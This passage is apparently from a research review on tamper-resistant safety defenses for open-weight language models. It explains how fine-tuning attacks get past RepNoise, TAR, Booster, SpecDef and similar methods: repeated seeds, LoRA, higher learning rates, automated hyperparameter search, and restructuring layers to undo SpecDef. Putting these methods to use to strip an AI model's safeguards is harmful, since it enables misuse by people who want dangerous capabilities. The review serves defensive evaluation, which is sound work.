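Finally, the attacks worked with harmless data. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behavior that RepNoise was supposed to remove. In the TAR re-tests, Qi and colleagues recovered much of the hazardous knowledge by training on biology text covering knowledge that the defense is meant to preserve. The new data didn't supply the hazardous knowledge, so it must still have been in the model.

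Most of these changes left the budget as the original papers would have described it unchanged, or nearly so:

| Change | Defense | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | RepNoise, TAR | Same for each run, but five tries |
| Training code | RepNoise, TAR | None |
| Learning-rate schedule | TAR | Same peak rate, steps and computation |
| LoRA instead of all weights | TAR | Same rate and steps, about 20% less computation |
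| Prompt format | TAR, first version | No training |
| Harmless examples | RepNoise | 100 examples for 25 epochs, with less than half the computation of the original 10,000-example attack |
| Other biology text | TAR | Same rate and steps, nearly three times the computation |

Only the last row shows a clearly higher cost, presumably because the texts were longer. Reporting only the learning rate and the number of steps and examples would have left out most of the other differences.

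### Counting the tries

If each run of an attack succeeds with probability q, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An attack that works 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and an 89% chance in ten. For the same reason, a tester can conclude little from a few failures. If five runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. If 40 runs all fail, that upper limit drops to about 7%.

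The training needed for repeated tries grows only in proportion to their number. Five attacks of 1,000 steps take 5,000 steps, the length of the longest attack that Tamirisa and colleagues say TAR can resist. An attacker with enough compute for that long attack could instead run the short one five times with different settings. The attacker also has to test each result, but anyone who finds settings that work on a released model can share them, so the next attacker needs only one run.

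A fine-tuning service can limit the number of tries, but it still can't count on an unlucky seed to stop the attacker.

How testers combine the results of many tries also matters. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks and used the average as the main result. They concluded that TAR was the first method to prove robust under what they considered rigorous testing. But 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single biology dataset, and only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defense. In a hypothetical case where 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and the two LoRA attacks raised it to 60%, the average would be 27.5%. The defense would look almost fully effective, even though an attacker would use LoRA and reach 60%.

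For a claim about determined attackers, the most successful attempt is the right result to report. An average is more relevant if the concern is a customer who weakens a model's safety by accident, because that customer isn't looking for the most damaging settings. An average also gives a rough idea of how much searching an attacker would need to do.

### How TamperBench searches

TamperBench, the benchmark that Hossain and colleagues built, makes the search part of the test. For each pair of model and attack, they ran 40 trials:

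1. A search program chooses the settings, using the scores from earlier trials to predict which settings will make the model most harmful.
2. The attack trains the model with those settings.
3. A judge grades the model's answers to harmful prompts on the StrongREJECT scale. The model also answers 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.
4. After 40 trials, the testers discard every attack that cost the model more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro accuracy. They report the most harmful result among the rest.

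The fine-tuning attacks share one set of options:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1e-6 to 1e-3 |
| Steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Distinct examples | 1,350 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Constant or cosine |
| Prompt format | Three options |
| LoRA rank, for LoRA attacks | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |
| LoRA alpha, for LoRA attacks | Twice the rank |

TamperBench's longest run trains for 1,024 steps with 16 examples each, or 16,384 examples counting repeats, which is about 12 passes over the data. (The published settings also list one epoch, which would end a run after 85 steps, but in the training library Hossain and colleagues used, a step limit normally overrides the number of epochs.) Zloczower and colleagues trained for longer, with three-epoch runs of 3,375 steps and 27,000 examples counting repeats. They deliberately kept the data and training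 objective fixed so that nobody could blame a defense's failure on an attack designed to beat it. TamperBench tests shorter attacks but allows much higher learning rates and many more tries.

If the program chose each number of steps equally often, the average trial would take 333 steps and all 40 trials in the search would take about 13,300, roughly as many as four of the three-epoch runs. Which study has the larger budget therefore depends on whether the comparison covers one attack or the whole search.

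Forty trials still cover only a small part of the possible settings. For LoRA, there are 6 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 144 combinations of steps, schedule, prompt format and rank, even before choosing a learning rate. The program concentrates on promising combinations but could easily miss the best one, so an attacker could achieve at least the reported harmfulness, and possibly more.

Giving the search more options doesn't always help the attacker. Hossain and colleagues ran a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 70 trials per search, in which the program could choose between AdamW and two other optimizers. The best attacks still used AdamW and scored about the same as before, around 0.63. Increasing the harmful data from 64 examples to 3,000 helped more, raising the best scores to around 0.7. A search over training settings therefore can't replace a test with more data.

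For each of the 21 models in the main study, including five with added defenses, the search found at least one attack that scored above 0.74 while preserving at least 90% of the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy. The most damaging attack on 14 of the models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the kind of wording people use to get around refusals. But jailbreak-tuning's average score of 0.84 was only slightly above the averages for plain full-parameter and LoRA fine-tuning, which were nearly equal, so an attacker didn't need an unusual method.

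### Why the search needs a capability limit

A program that searches only for high harmfulness scores may find settings that produce a useless model. This happened with the full-parameter attack that cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing on ten-option questions. With the limit, an attack on this model counts only if accuracy stays above about 53%.

The model that fell to 18% could still get a high StrongREJECT score because the judge grades how convincing and specific an answer is, and a model can write a confident, detailed answer that is wrong in substance. Hossain and colleagues therefore doubt that such a model would give an attacker much practical help. The limit can also keep defenses such as SDD, which try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, from looking like failures when they work as intended.

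The limit allows Qwen3-8B's accuracy to fall by about six points, but with 560 questions, chance could move it by about four, so chance will decide some borderline cases. The program also searches for harmfulness alone, and the testers apply the limit only at the end. Some of the 40 trials may therefore test settings that are later discarded, and a search that considered both harmfulness and accuracy might find stronger attacks.

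The limit causes a bigger problem when a defense has already damaged the model, because the limit is relative to the accuracy just before the attack. A defended model that starts at 18% only has to stay above about 16%, so an attack can count as a success even though the attacked model is of little use to anyone. To judge a defense fairly, a tester also has to compare the defended model's abilities with the original model's.

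### Seven defenses on three models

Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven alignment-stage defenses and applied each one to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mostly using the original papers' settings. They then ran the same searches on all 21 defended models. The scores below are averages over the malicious attacks.

| Defense | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Penalizes how much one simulated harmful step would help | Within 0.04 of the undefended model* |
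| CRL | Pulls the activations for different harmful prompts together, so that the model can't give each one a detailed answer | Within 0.04 of the undefended model* |
| RSN-Tune | Trains refusals into neurons that general tasks don't rely on | Within 0.04 of the undefended model* |
| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests | Within 0.04 of the undefended model* |
| TAR | Rehearses fine-tuning attacks during training | 0.79 against 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no gain on the other two |
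| T-Vaccine | Applies Vaccine's disturbances only to the layers most relevant to safety | 0.70 or higher, with severe damage to both Llama models |
| CTRL | Rewrites training answers so that the model finds them more predictable | 0.70 or higher, with severe damage to both Llama models |

*On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

T-Vaccine and CTRL damaged the two Llama models before any attack. The models scored between 38% and 46% on MMLU-Pro without a defense and between 7% and 9% with either of these, which is no better than guessing. They often just copied one of the worked examples in the prompt. Ordinary training on CTRL's data did similar damage, so the CTRL method itself may not be the cause. The T-Vaccine paper measured the model's usefulness only after fine-tuning it for a particular task, which could have hidden this kind of damage.

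TAR's gain of 0.06 on one model is small. The version that TAR's developers released had a larger gain, with a score under the worst attack 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. It also kept some of its protection on average, refusing 38% of the harmful prompts across the malicious attacks, against 10% for the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was only 18%, compared with about 45% without TAR. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. When a judge model read the full answers, accuracy rose to 24%, still far below the original.

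How much TAR helps also depends on the judge. With the small fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge, the released TAR model averaged 0.41 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. This substantial difference suggests that TAR made some refusals more durable, but TAR also left the model much less useful.

A rebuilt defense can also fail because it was rebuilt incorrectly. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by running weaker attacks. In these checks, Booster lowered the score of Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03, and T-Vaccine roughly reproduced a good result from its original paper. Because both defenses worked against weaker attacks, their failure in the full search is informative. RSN-Tune showed no benefit in its check, even with the original code, so it was already doubtful and the full search adds little.

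CRL's result is a reason to be cautious about rankings of defenses. Hossain and colleagues called CRL a leading defense in the abstract of an earlier version of their work, where it was named Triplet. In the later version, the released CRL model averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. It did somewhat better when the fine-tuning data was harmless, averaging 0.26 against the undefended model's 0.35.

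### A weak attack and a strong one

The developers of several of these defenses had a weaker attacker in mind, and the default settings may not suit newer models. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried tuning two of the defenses against a smaller attack. They chose Booster and TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR that simulates a single training step where the original simulates 64. For each of the three models, the experiment had three stages:

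1. They ran a 40-trial search for the most damaging LoRA attack on the undefended model, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data.
2. They tried 30 combinations of settings for each defense and kept the one that left the model least harmful after that attack.
3. They searched again for the best weak attack and the best full-strength LoRA attack on the tuned defenses.

The weak attack includes far fewer harmful presentations than the full-strength attack. At a batch size of 16, its 64 steps include 1,024 presentations, of which 2%, or about 20, are harmful. The full-strength attack includes up to 16,384 harmful presentations, 800 times as many. Even Booster's original default attack includes 2,000. However, the attacker could still choose the learning rate in the weak attack.

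Tuning the defenses helped against the weak attack. Tuned Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuned TAR-V lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. (The paper doesn't make clear whether the starting scores are for the undefended models or for the defenses with their default settings.) The paper presents these three of the six combinations of defense and model as examples of improvement, so the other three probably improved less. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of the six combinations. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, Booster reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy by 14 points before tuning and by 8 after.

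Against the full-strength attack, tuning made no useful difference. Every version of Booster and TAR-V, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82.

The score of 0.07 is stronger evidence for the defense than most results under a small attack, because it comes from the third stage, where the attacker had a fresh set of tries against the finished defense within the same limits. On Qwen3-8B, Booster withstood these extra tries but failed when each try had a larger budget. The strong attack allowed both more steps and more harmful data, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing a few budgets in between would show where the defense starts to fail.

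A defense against weaker attackers can therefore be useful. Booster could help a provider that limits training to a small number of steps, or one whose customers upload a few harmful answers by mistake. But Booster's score under the weak attack didn't predict its score under the strong one, and choosing its settings based on the weak attack didn't make it more durable.

Qi and colleagues draw a comparison with ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and buyers don't take it to mean that nobody can ever open it. A similar rating for Booster on Qwen3-8B would cover 64 steps with 2% harmful data. It wouldn't apply to another model, since the tuned version on Llama-3-8B still reached 0.41 under the same limits.

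## Why does protection wear off as training continues?

Developers can't know in advance how long an attack will last, so they train their defenses against something simpler, such as a small disturbance or a short simulated attack. After surveying 15 defenses, Zloczower and colleagues argue that protection wears off because the simplified attack always has limits that a real attacker can exceed.

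The defenses differ in aim. Anchoring defenses, such as Vaccine, Booster and TAR, try to keep the model from learning harmful answers. Self-destruction defenses, such as CTRAP and SDD, let the model learn them but try to ruin its general ability in the process.

### Four templates for a defense

Zloczower and colleagues also sort the defenses by training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. In the formulas below, w is the model's weights and H(w) is its error on harmful answers, so a low H(w) means the model has learned to give them. S(w) is the error on safe answers to harmful prompts, C(w) is the error on ordinary tasks, and A(w) is the sum of S(w) and C(w).

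| Template | Objective | What the developers train against | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded change | Largest A(w + δ) for any allowed δ, plus λC(w) | The worst disturbance δ within a fixed limit | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | A(w) − βH(w) + γP(w) | The structure P that harmful text produces in the activations | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | A(w) + λR(w′) | The weights w′ after a short simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, TAR, CTRAP |
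| Coupling | A(w) + K(w) | A link K between harmful learning and loss of ability | SDD, SEAM |

The other Greek letters are weights that the developers choose. R penalizes the outcome they want to avoid after the simulated attack, which is progress on harmful answers in Booster and a model that still works in CTRAP.

The templates are greatly simplified. For example, they all include a term for error on ordinary tasks, but Vaccine and Booster train only on harmful prompts. Antibody fits two templates because it combines a flatness term with a simulated step.

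**Bounded change.** Vaccine adds a disturbance ε to the activations and solves

minimize over w, maximize over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ: S(w, ε)

where ρ limits the total size of the disturbance across all layers. Finding the worst disturbance exactly would take too long, so Huang and colleagues use a straight-line approximation. It points the disturbance in the direction that raises the error fastest and gives it the full size ρ. Each training step then needs two passes through the model, one to find the disturbance and one to learn to withstand it.

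They chose this design after noticing that harmful fine-tuning shifts the model's activations on safety prompts, and that the shift grows with the fraction of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. They conjecture that the shift breaks the safety training. Their evidence is that the shift and the harmful score rise together, which doesn't show that one causes the other.

If they are right, an attack could outgrow the defense. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. When fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the output shifts by ΔW·x, so doubling ΔW doubles the shift. The developers applied the limit ρ only while training the defense, and an attacker's training has no such limit.

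The noise in RepNoise is meant to remove information from the model's activations that an attacker's training could use. But the activations depend on the weights, which the attacker can change. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues object that harmful fine-tuning can, under some conditions, reshape the activations again.

**Look-ahead.** Booster's objective is

S(w) + λ[H(w) − H(w − s·g/‖g‖)]

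where g is the gradient of the harmful error and s is the length of the simulated step. The part in square brackets is the fall in harmful error after that one step. For a small s, the fall is roughly s‖g‖, so Booster mostly penalizes a large harmful gradient. Huang and colleagues point out the resemblance to gradient-size penalties that other researchers use to make models generalize better. The penalty applies at the released weights and one step away from them. It puts no direct limit on how large the gradient becomes after 2,000 steps.

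TAR looks further ahead, with simulated attacks of 64 steps. Its objective is

λ₁ × average of T(attack(w)) + λ₂ × retain(w)

where T measures how unsafe the model is after a simulated attack and the second term preserves its ordinary abilities. Differentiating through every step of the attack would be impractical, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the change that the attack makes to the weights as if it were a constant.

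A small version of the wearing-off problem also appeared during TAR's own training. In the version that removes hazardous knowledge, the first objective was to make the simulated attacker's error as high as possible. The model learned to make that error rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but it stayed low in later steps. A second objective rewarded the model for being maximally uncertain in its predictions after the attack, and this eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

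**Coupling.** SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced, tries to make harmful learning damage the model directly. Its objective has three parts: one raises the error on harmful answers, one trains refusals, and one is the cosine between the harmful gradient and the gradient on ordinary tasks. Minimizing the cosine pushes the two gradients in opposite directions. For a small enough step of plain gradient descent on harmful data, the resulting change in the ordinary error is about

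−η × ‖g_harmful‖ × ‖g_ordinary‖ × cosine

where η is the learning rate. If the cosine is −1, the ordinary error rises as fast as it can for gradients of that size.

According to Wang and colleagues, earlier defenses make an attack harder but leave the model trainable on harmful data, because the harmful gradient still leads toward lower harmful error. SEAM is supposed to make the harmful and benign gradients oppose each other, so that following the harmful one damages the model's general performance. But it sets up this opposition around the released weights, and both gradients change as the attacker trains. The paper's theorem bounds the error in a shortcut for computing the cosine term and doesn't cover how long the opposition lasts.

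In this design, a longer attack should help the defender. Wang and colleagues worried that a short attack would do too little damage to the model, so they included the part that raises the model's error on harmful data, which forces the attacker to take more steps. Testers therefore need to try short attacks on self-destruction defenses as well as long ones.

### Does a limited rehearsal mean limited protection?

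A defense can sometimes withstand attacks longer than those it rehearsed, since models often generalize beyond their training. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR resisted some attacks of hundreds of steps after rehearsing only 64, and Patcher's protection also outlasted its rehearsals. The four templates explain why nobody can guarantee protection against a longer attack, but they don't prove that the protection will fail.

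Zloczower and colleagues go further and predict that, with enough training, the model leaves the region where the defense works. The rise in harmfulness in their 72 long runs fits this prediction, but the main results don't show whether leaving such a region caused it. For Vaccine, a more direct test would be to measure the shift in activations at each checkpoint and check whether harmfulness starts to rise when the shift exceeds ρ.

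### What a longer rehearsal buys

Patcher is the clearest attempt to fix the problem by rehearsing longer attacks. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, its objective is

m × S(w + δ) + (1 − m) × S(w)

where δ is the total change that a simulated attack made to the weights and m is 0.5. Each 300-step attack supplies the δ for 1,000 defense steps, and 15 rounds of this take 4,500 simulated attack steps in total. Running a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defense steps would take 4.5 million.

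The paper includes a mathematical argument for longer rehearsals. Ideally, the defender would follow the gradient that best improves safety after the real attack. The exact gradient depends on how every step of that attack would change if the released weights were slightly different. The defender instead uses the gradient at the end of the simulated attack, which is easier to compute but partly wrong. Proposition 1 limits the relative error σ, which is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true gradient:

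σ ≤ η[M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

T_test is the number of steps in the real attack, and T_train is the number in the rehearsal. M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe errors change as the weights move. G limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. The limit on the defender's error grows with the gap between the real attack and the rehearsal.

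It also grows with the length of the real attack, even if the rehearsal is just as long. The first term arises because the defender's shortcut ignores how the attack's path depends on its starting point, and the resulting error can grow larger over a longer path.

Some made-up numbers show the sizes involved. Suppose that η × M₋ and η × M₊ × G are both 0.0001. The paper's exact formula, including the smaller terms, then gives these limits on σ:

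| Real attack | Rehearsal | Limit on σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 50 steps | 0.48 |
| 2,000 steps | 300 steps | 0.45 |
| 2,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 0.22 |
| 4,000 steps | 300 steps | 1.16 |

When σ is below 1, a small enough training step in the approximate direction still improves safety after the attack. That guarantee doesn't hold in the last row, but training might still help, because the value there is an upper limit and the actual error could be much smaller.

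The proof also needs strong assumptions. The real attack has to use plain gradient descent with the same data and the same small learning rate as the rehearsal. Patcher's own experiments use AdamW, and its test attacks use different harmful examples from the rehearsal. The proposition also concerns only the quality of the defender's gradient, so it doesn't predict how harmful the attacked model will be.

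Patcher's developers then varied the length of the simulated attack. With 50 steps, Patcher gave little protection against the default 2,000-step attack. Protection improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps, then leveled off. The developers suggest that long simulated attacks drift away from the path of the real one because the attacker's data differs from the defender's.

The paper presents this experiment as support for Proposition 1, but the proposition can't explain much of the improvement. Training the defense against 300 attack steps instead of 50 shrinks the gap to a 2,000-step attack from 1,950 steps to 1,700, or by only 13%. The measured improvement was much larger than that would suggest. A simpler explanation is that 50 steps may hardly make a model harmful, which leaves the defense little harmful behavior to train against.

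A simulated attack also becomes outdated as the defense changes the model. In tests of Patcher, reusing each simulated attack's δ for 200, 500 or 1,000 defense steps led to attack success rates of 13.1%, 14.1% and 20.9%, averaged over three sets of prompts. A second proposition in the paper predicts that reuse has little effect within limits. The results fit that prediction up to 500 steps, but the paper's default of 1,000 saves computation and gives less protection.

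Whether protection lasts depends on the direction in which an attack moves the model's weights, as well as on how long the attack runs. Patcher simulates ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers. It was also tested against direct preference optimization, which here trains the model to prefer a harmful answer over a refusal. After about 500 steps, the probability of refusals dropped sharply. A defense can therefore withstand the kind of attack it simulated and still fail against one that moves the weights in a different direction.

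### A small example: shrinking the harmful gradient

Booster's penalty aims to make the harmful gradient smaller. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show why this may not buy much time.

Suppose a model becomes harmful once a single weight has moved by 0.1. In the undefended model, the harmful gradient is a constant 1. A defense reduces it to 0.1. With plain gradient descent, each step moves the weight by the learning rate times the gradient.

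| Model and attack | Movement per step | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, plain gradient descent at 1e-4 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| Defended, plain gradient descent at 1e-4 | 0.00001 | 10,000 |
| Defended, plain gradient descent at 1e-3 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| Defended, Adam at 1e-4 | about 0.0001 | about 1,000 |

The defense makes the attack ten times slower, and the attacker can cancel that by training for ten times as many steps or using a learning rate ten times as high.

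With Adam, the attacker may not need to do either. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by a running estimate of their typical size, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient is ten times smaller, both shrink by the same factor and the update hardly changes. The same is true of AdamW, which most of the tests use.

The tiny constant is usually 1e-8, and it would matter only if the gradients were extremely small. If the gradient of a model with 7 billion weights has a total length of 1, a typical entry is about 1/√7,000,000,000, or 1.2e-5. A tenfold reduction makes it 1.2e-6, which is still more than 100 times the constant.

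However, this cancellation depends on the attack data being mostly harmful. With a mixed dataset, Adam divides by the typical size of the combined gradient. If most of that gradient comes from film reviews or mathematics problems, shrinking only the harmful part leaves the divisor almost unchanged, so the harmful examples move the weights less. This might help explain why Booster's advantage shrank as the harmful fraction rose in some tests, though those tests don't isolate the effect.

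In real training, unlike in the illustration, the gradient also differs from weight to weight and changes as the attack proceeds. Zloczower and colleagues describe one possible mechanism, in which the released model sits on a nearly flat stretch with steeper ground beyond it, but they don't claim that every anchoring defense works this way. If the gradient in the example were small for only the first tenth of the distance, plain gradient descent would need 1,000 steps to cross the flat part and 900 for the rest, a total of 1,900, which is less than twice the undefended figure.

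Raising the learning rate has limits too. Where the error curves sharply, a large step overshoots and increases the error. On a simple bowl-shaped error with curvature c, plain gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above 2/c. With a curvature of 10,000, the limit is 2e-4, so the attack at 1e-3 in the table would fail and the attacker would have to take more steps instead.

### How much delay do real defenses cause?

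In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measured the delay at several learning rates. They trained protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology until the models answered more than 60% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The table gives the average number of steps this took over three seeds.

| Learning rate | Undefended | SAM-unlearning | RepNoise | TAR |
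|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 93 | Not within 510 | Not within 510 | Not within 510 |
| 5e-6 | 30 | 73 | 40 | 126 |
| 8e-6 | 20 | 46 | 30 | 76 |
| 1e-5 | 20 | 43 | 30 | 66 |
| 3e-5 | 10 | 63 | 33 | 66 |

All three defenses look durable at a learning rate of 1e-6, but at 5e-6 none lasted beyond about 126 steps on average. TAR caused the longest delay, three to seven times the undefended figure at the four higher rates. Part of that comes from the TAR model's lower starting accuracy, which was 29% compared with 48% for the undefended model.

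For TAR, doubling the learning rate from 5e-6 to 1e-5 roughly halved the number of steps, so the product of the two stayed near 0.0006, consistent with the simple arithmetic. This relationship does not hold at either end of the table. Tripling the rate from 1e-5 to 3e-5 did not reduce the number of steps needed against any of the defenses. At 1e-6, RepNoise and SAM-unlearning still resisted the attack after 510 steps, which should have been enough by this measure. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn below about 1e-6, probably because such small updates get lost in rounding.

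### Can a defender slow training down on purpose?

A flat error surface lets the attacker raise the learning rate, so Rosati and colleagues studied making the surface more sharply curved. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, had presented an earlier version of this idea as a way to prevent all further training.

They start from standard results on how many steps an optimizer needs. For a bowl-shaped error and the best possible method that uses only gradients, this many steps are enough:

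k ≥ √(2L × distance² / ε) − 1

Here L is at least as large as the sharpest curvature, the distance is measured from the starting weights to the solution, and ε is how close the attacker wants to get to the lowest possible error. Quadrupling L roughly doubles the number of steps. This is a worst-case guarantee, so an attack on a particular model could succeed sooner.

Defenders are left with changing the curvature, because the other two options are difficult. Fine-tuning usually starts close to a good solution, and earlier attempts to increase that distance didn't work. Bad solutions that could trap the attacker are rare and hard to find.

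Rosati and colleagues prove that a defender can guarantee a minimum curvature by raising the largest singular value of a weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. The minimum depends on how the model's matrices align with one another. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a very large factor and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output.

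Even a model with two weights can become harder to train without its output changing. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct product of a and b is 1. With a = 1 and b = 1, the sharpest curvature is a² + b² = 2, so plain gradient descent is stable at learning rates up to 1. With a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, the output is the same, but the curvature is about a million and the highest stable rate is about 0.000002.

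In tests of SpecDef on Llama-3.1-8B with harmful BeaverTails data, a factor of one million made training break down at all five learning rates in all three seeds. Smaller factors could speed up the attack. At a learning rate of 1e-6, a factor of 1,000 cut the average run from 293 steps to 33, and the average harmfulness at the end was 0.67, though training broke down in at least one seed. Rosati and colleagues had expected some speedup at small factors, because gradients grow before training becomes unstable. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, one of the main reasons to release a model's weights.

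### How an attacker can restore the speed

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the defense can undo it by spreading the stretching over additional layers, so that no single layer has an extreme singular value. If k layers share a stretch of size M, each needs only the k-th root of M. For example, three layers can produce a stretch of one million if each stretches by 100.

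The model grows in proportion to the number of added layers, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. The defender has to square the factor to force the attacker to use twice as many layers.

The attack also worked in practice. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to all the layers of a small model, SmolLM2-360M, and then reversed it. The attacker had to make the protected model about four times larger with a factor of 100,000, and about ten times larger with a factor of 10 million. At the larger factor, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases would be a burden, especially for a large model, but they wouldn't stop a well-funded attacker.

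The paper concludes that the same attack defeats any defense for open weights that works by slowing harmful training, but its theorems establish less than that. They cover changes that leave the model's outputs almost the same while raising the curvature without limit, under some technical assumptions about the data and the network. Booster, TAR and Patcher change how the model behaves and don't try to raise the curvature without limit, so the theorems don't prove that they must fail. In the measurements above, a higher learning rate was enough against TAR and RepNoise, so an attacker didn't need the paper's more elaborate attack.

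Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defense, from security, where somebody is. SpecDef could prevent a user from removing a model's safeguards by accident, because ordinary fine-tuning would fail. But a test limited to ordinary fine-tuning would greatly overstate SpecDef's strength against a deliberate attacker. The attack that defeats SpecDef changes the model's architecture, which a budget listing only learning rate, steps, data and trainable weights leaves out.

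## Has any defense held up under a large budget?

The strongest candidate is a defense that keeps dangerous material out of a model's training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

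O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology that Qi and colleagues also used. A model can score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions. One leaves out the questions that three other models answered correctly from the answer options alone. The other has the model rate each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. On the first version, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%. On the second, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%, where guessing gives 25%. General ability hardly changed. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% across four other tests, and the filtered one averaged 55.5%.

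O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on scientific papers about the filtered subjects. The longest attack ran for two epochs, or 10,000 steps in batches of 16, and covered 305 million tokens. They report the regained accuracy only as curves, but describe the filtered models as resistant for all 10,000 steps and more than ten times as resistant as the best defenses applied after training. They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, which left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. The same training quickly weakened circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text.

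The curves average four runs, two that trained all the weights and two that used LoRA, so they may understate the damage from the most harmful run. All four used a learning rate of 2e-5, which is probably low for LoRA. O'Brien and colleagues tried to tune their attacks but expect other attacks to work better.

### What still got through

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a model could answer from a paper's abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the same open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper may not need much help from the model.

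Attacks that alter a model's internal activations also worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions. They failed when the model rated each answer separately, so they may have improved its ability to exploit the multiple-choice format more than its knowledge of biology.

### How large is an attack of 10,000 steps?

O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with those in ten earlier papers that tried to recover similar biology knowledge. Groups led by Hu, Fan, Che and Sheshadri used at most 20 steps, and Muhamed's group used 398. Qian's group, Deeb and Roger, and Łucki's group all used more than 1,000. The last column below shows steps multiplied by batch size, which is an upper limit because a paper's largest batch and longest run may come from different experiments.

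| Lead author | Distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Presentations, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Fan | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Sheshadri | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Muhamed | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Qian | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
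| Łucki | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| O'Brien | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The attacks range from 8 to 10,000 steps, but ranking them by presentations gives a different order. Łucki's group ran the longest of the earlier attacks, with one example per step. Tamirisa and colleagues used a sixth as many steps but up to 21 times as many presentations. The table may understate some budgets, since Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resists attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

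Even the largest of these attacks used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. It took 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two GPUs), while training one model took about 15,600 GPU-hours on a slightly older chip. O'Brien and colleagues concede that extra training steps take little compute. They expect good data to be harder to get, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. But once somebody has shared a dataset, later attackers don't have to pay to create it.

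### Developers report more resistance than outsiders find

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defenses hold for only several hundred steps when outsiders test them. Hossain and colleagues repeat the observation but give both figures in steps.

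Some of the gap between developers' and outsiders' results may come from the units they use. At a batch size of 16, 10,000 examples take 625 steps, so a developer's "10,000 examples" and an outsider's "several hundred steps" could describe the same amount of training. It is fairer to compare results for one defense in one unit. TAR's developers claimed it withstood 5,000 steps, but outsiders broke it with attacks of 1,000 steps or fewer, so for this defense, at least, units don't explain the gap.

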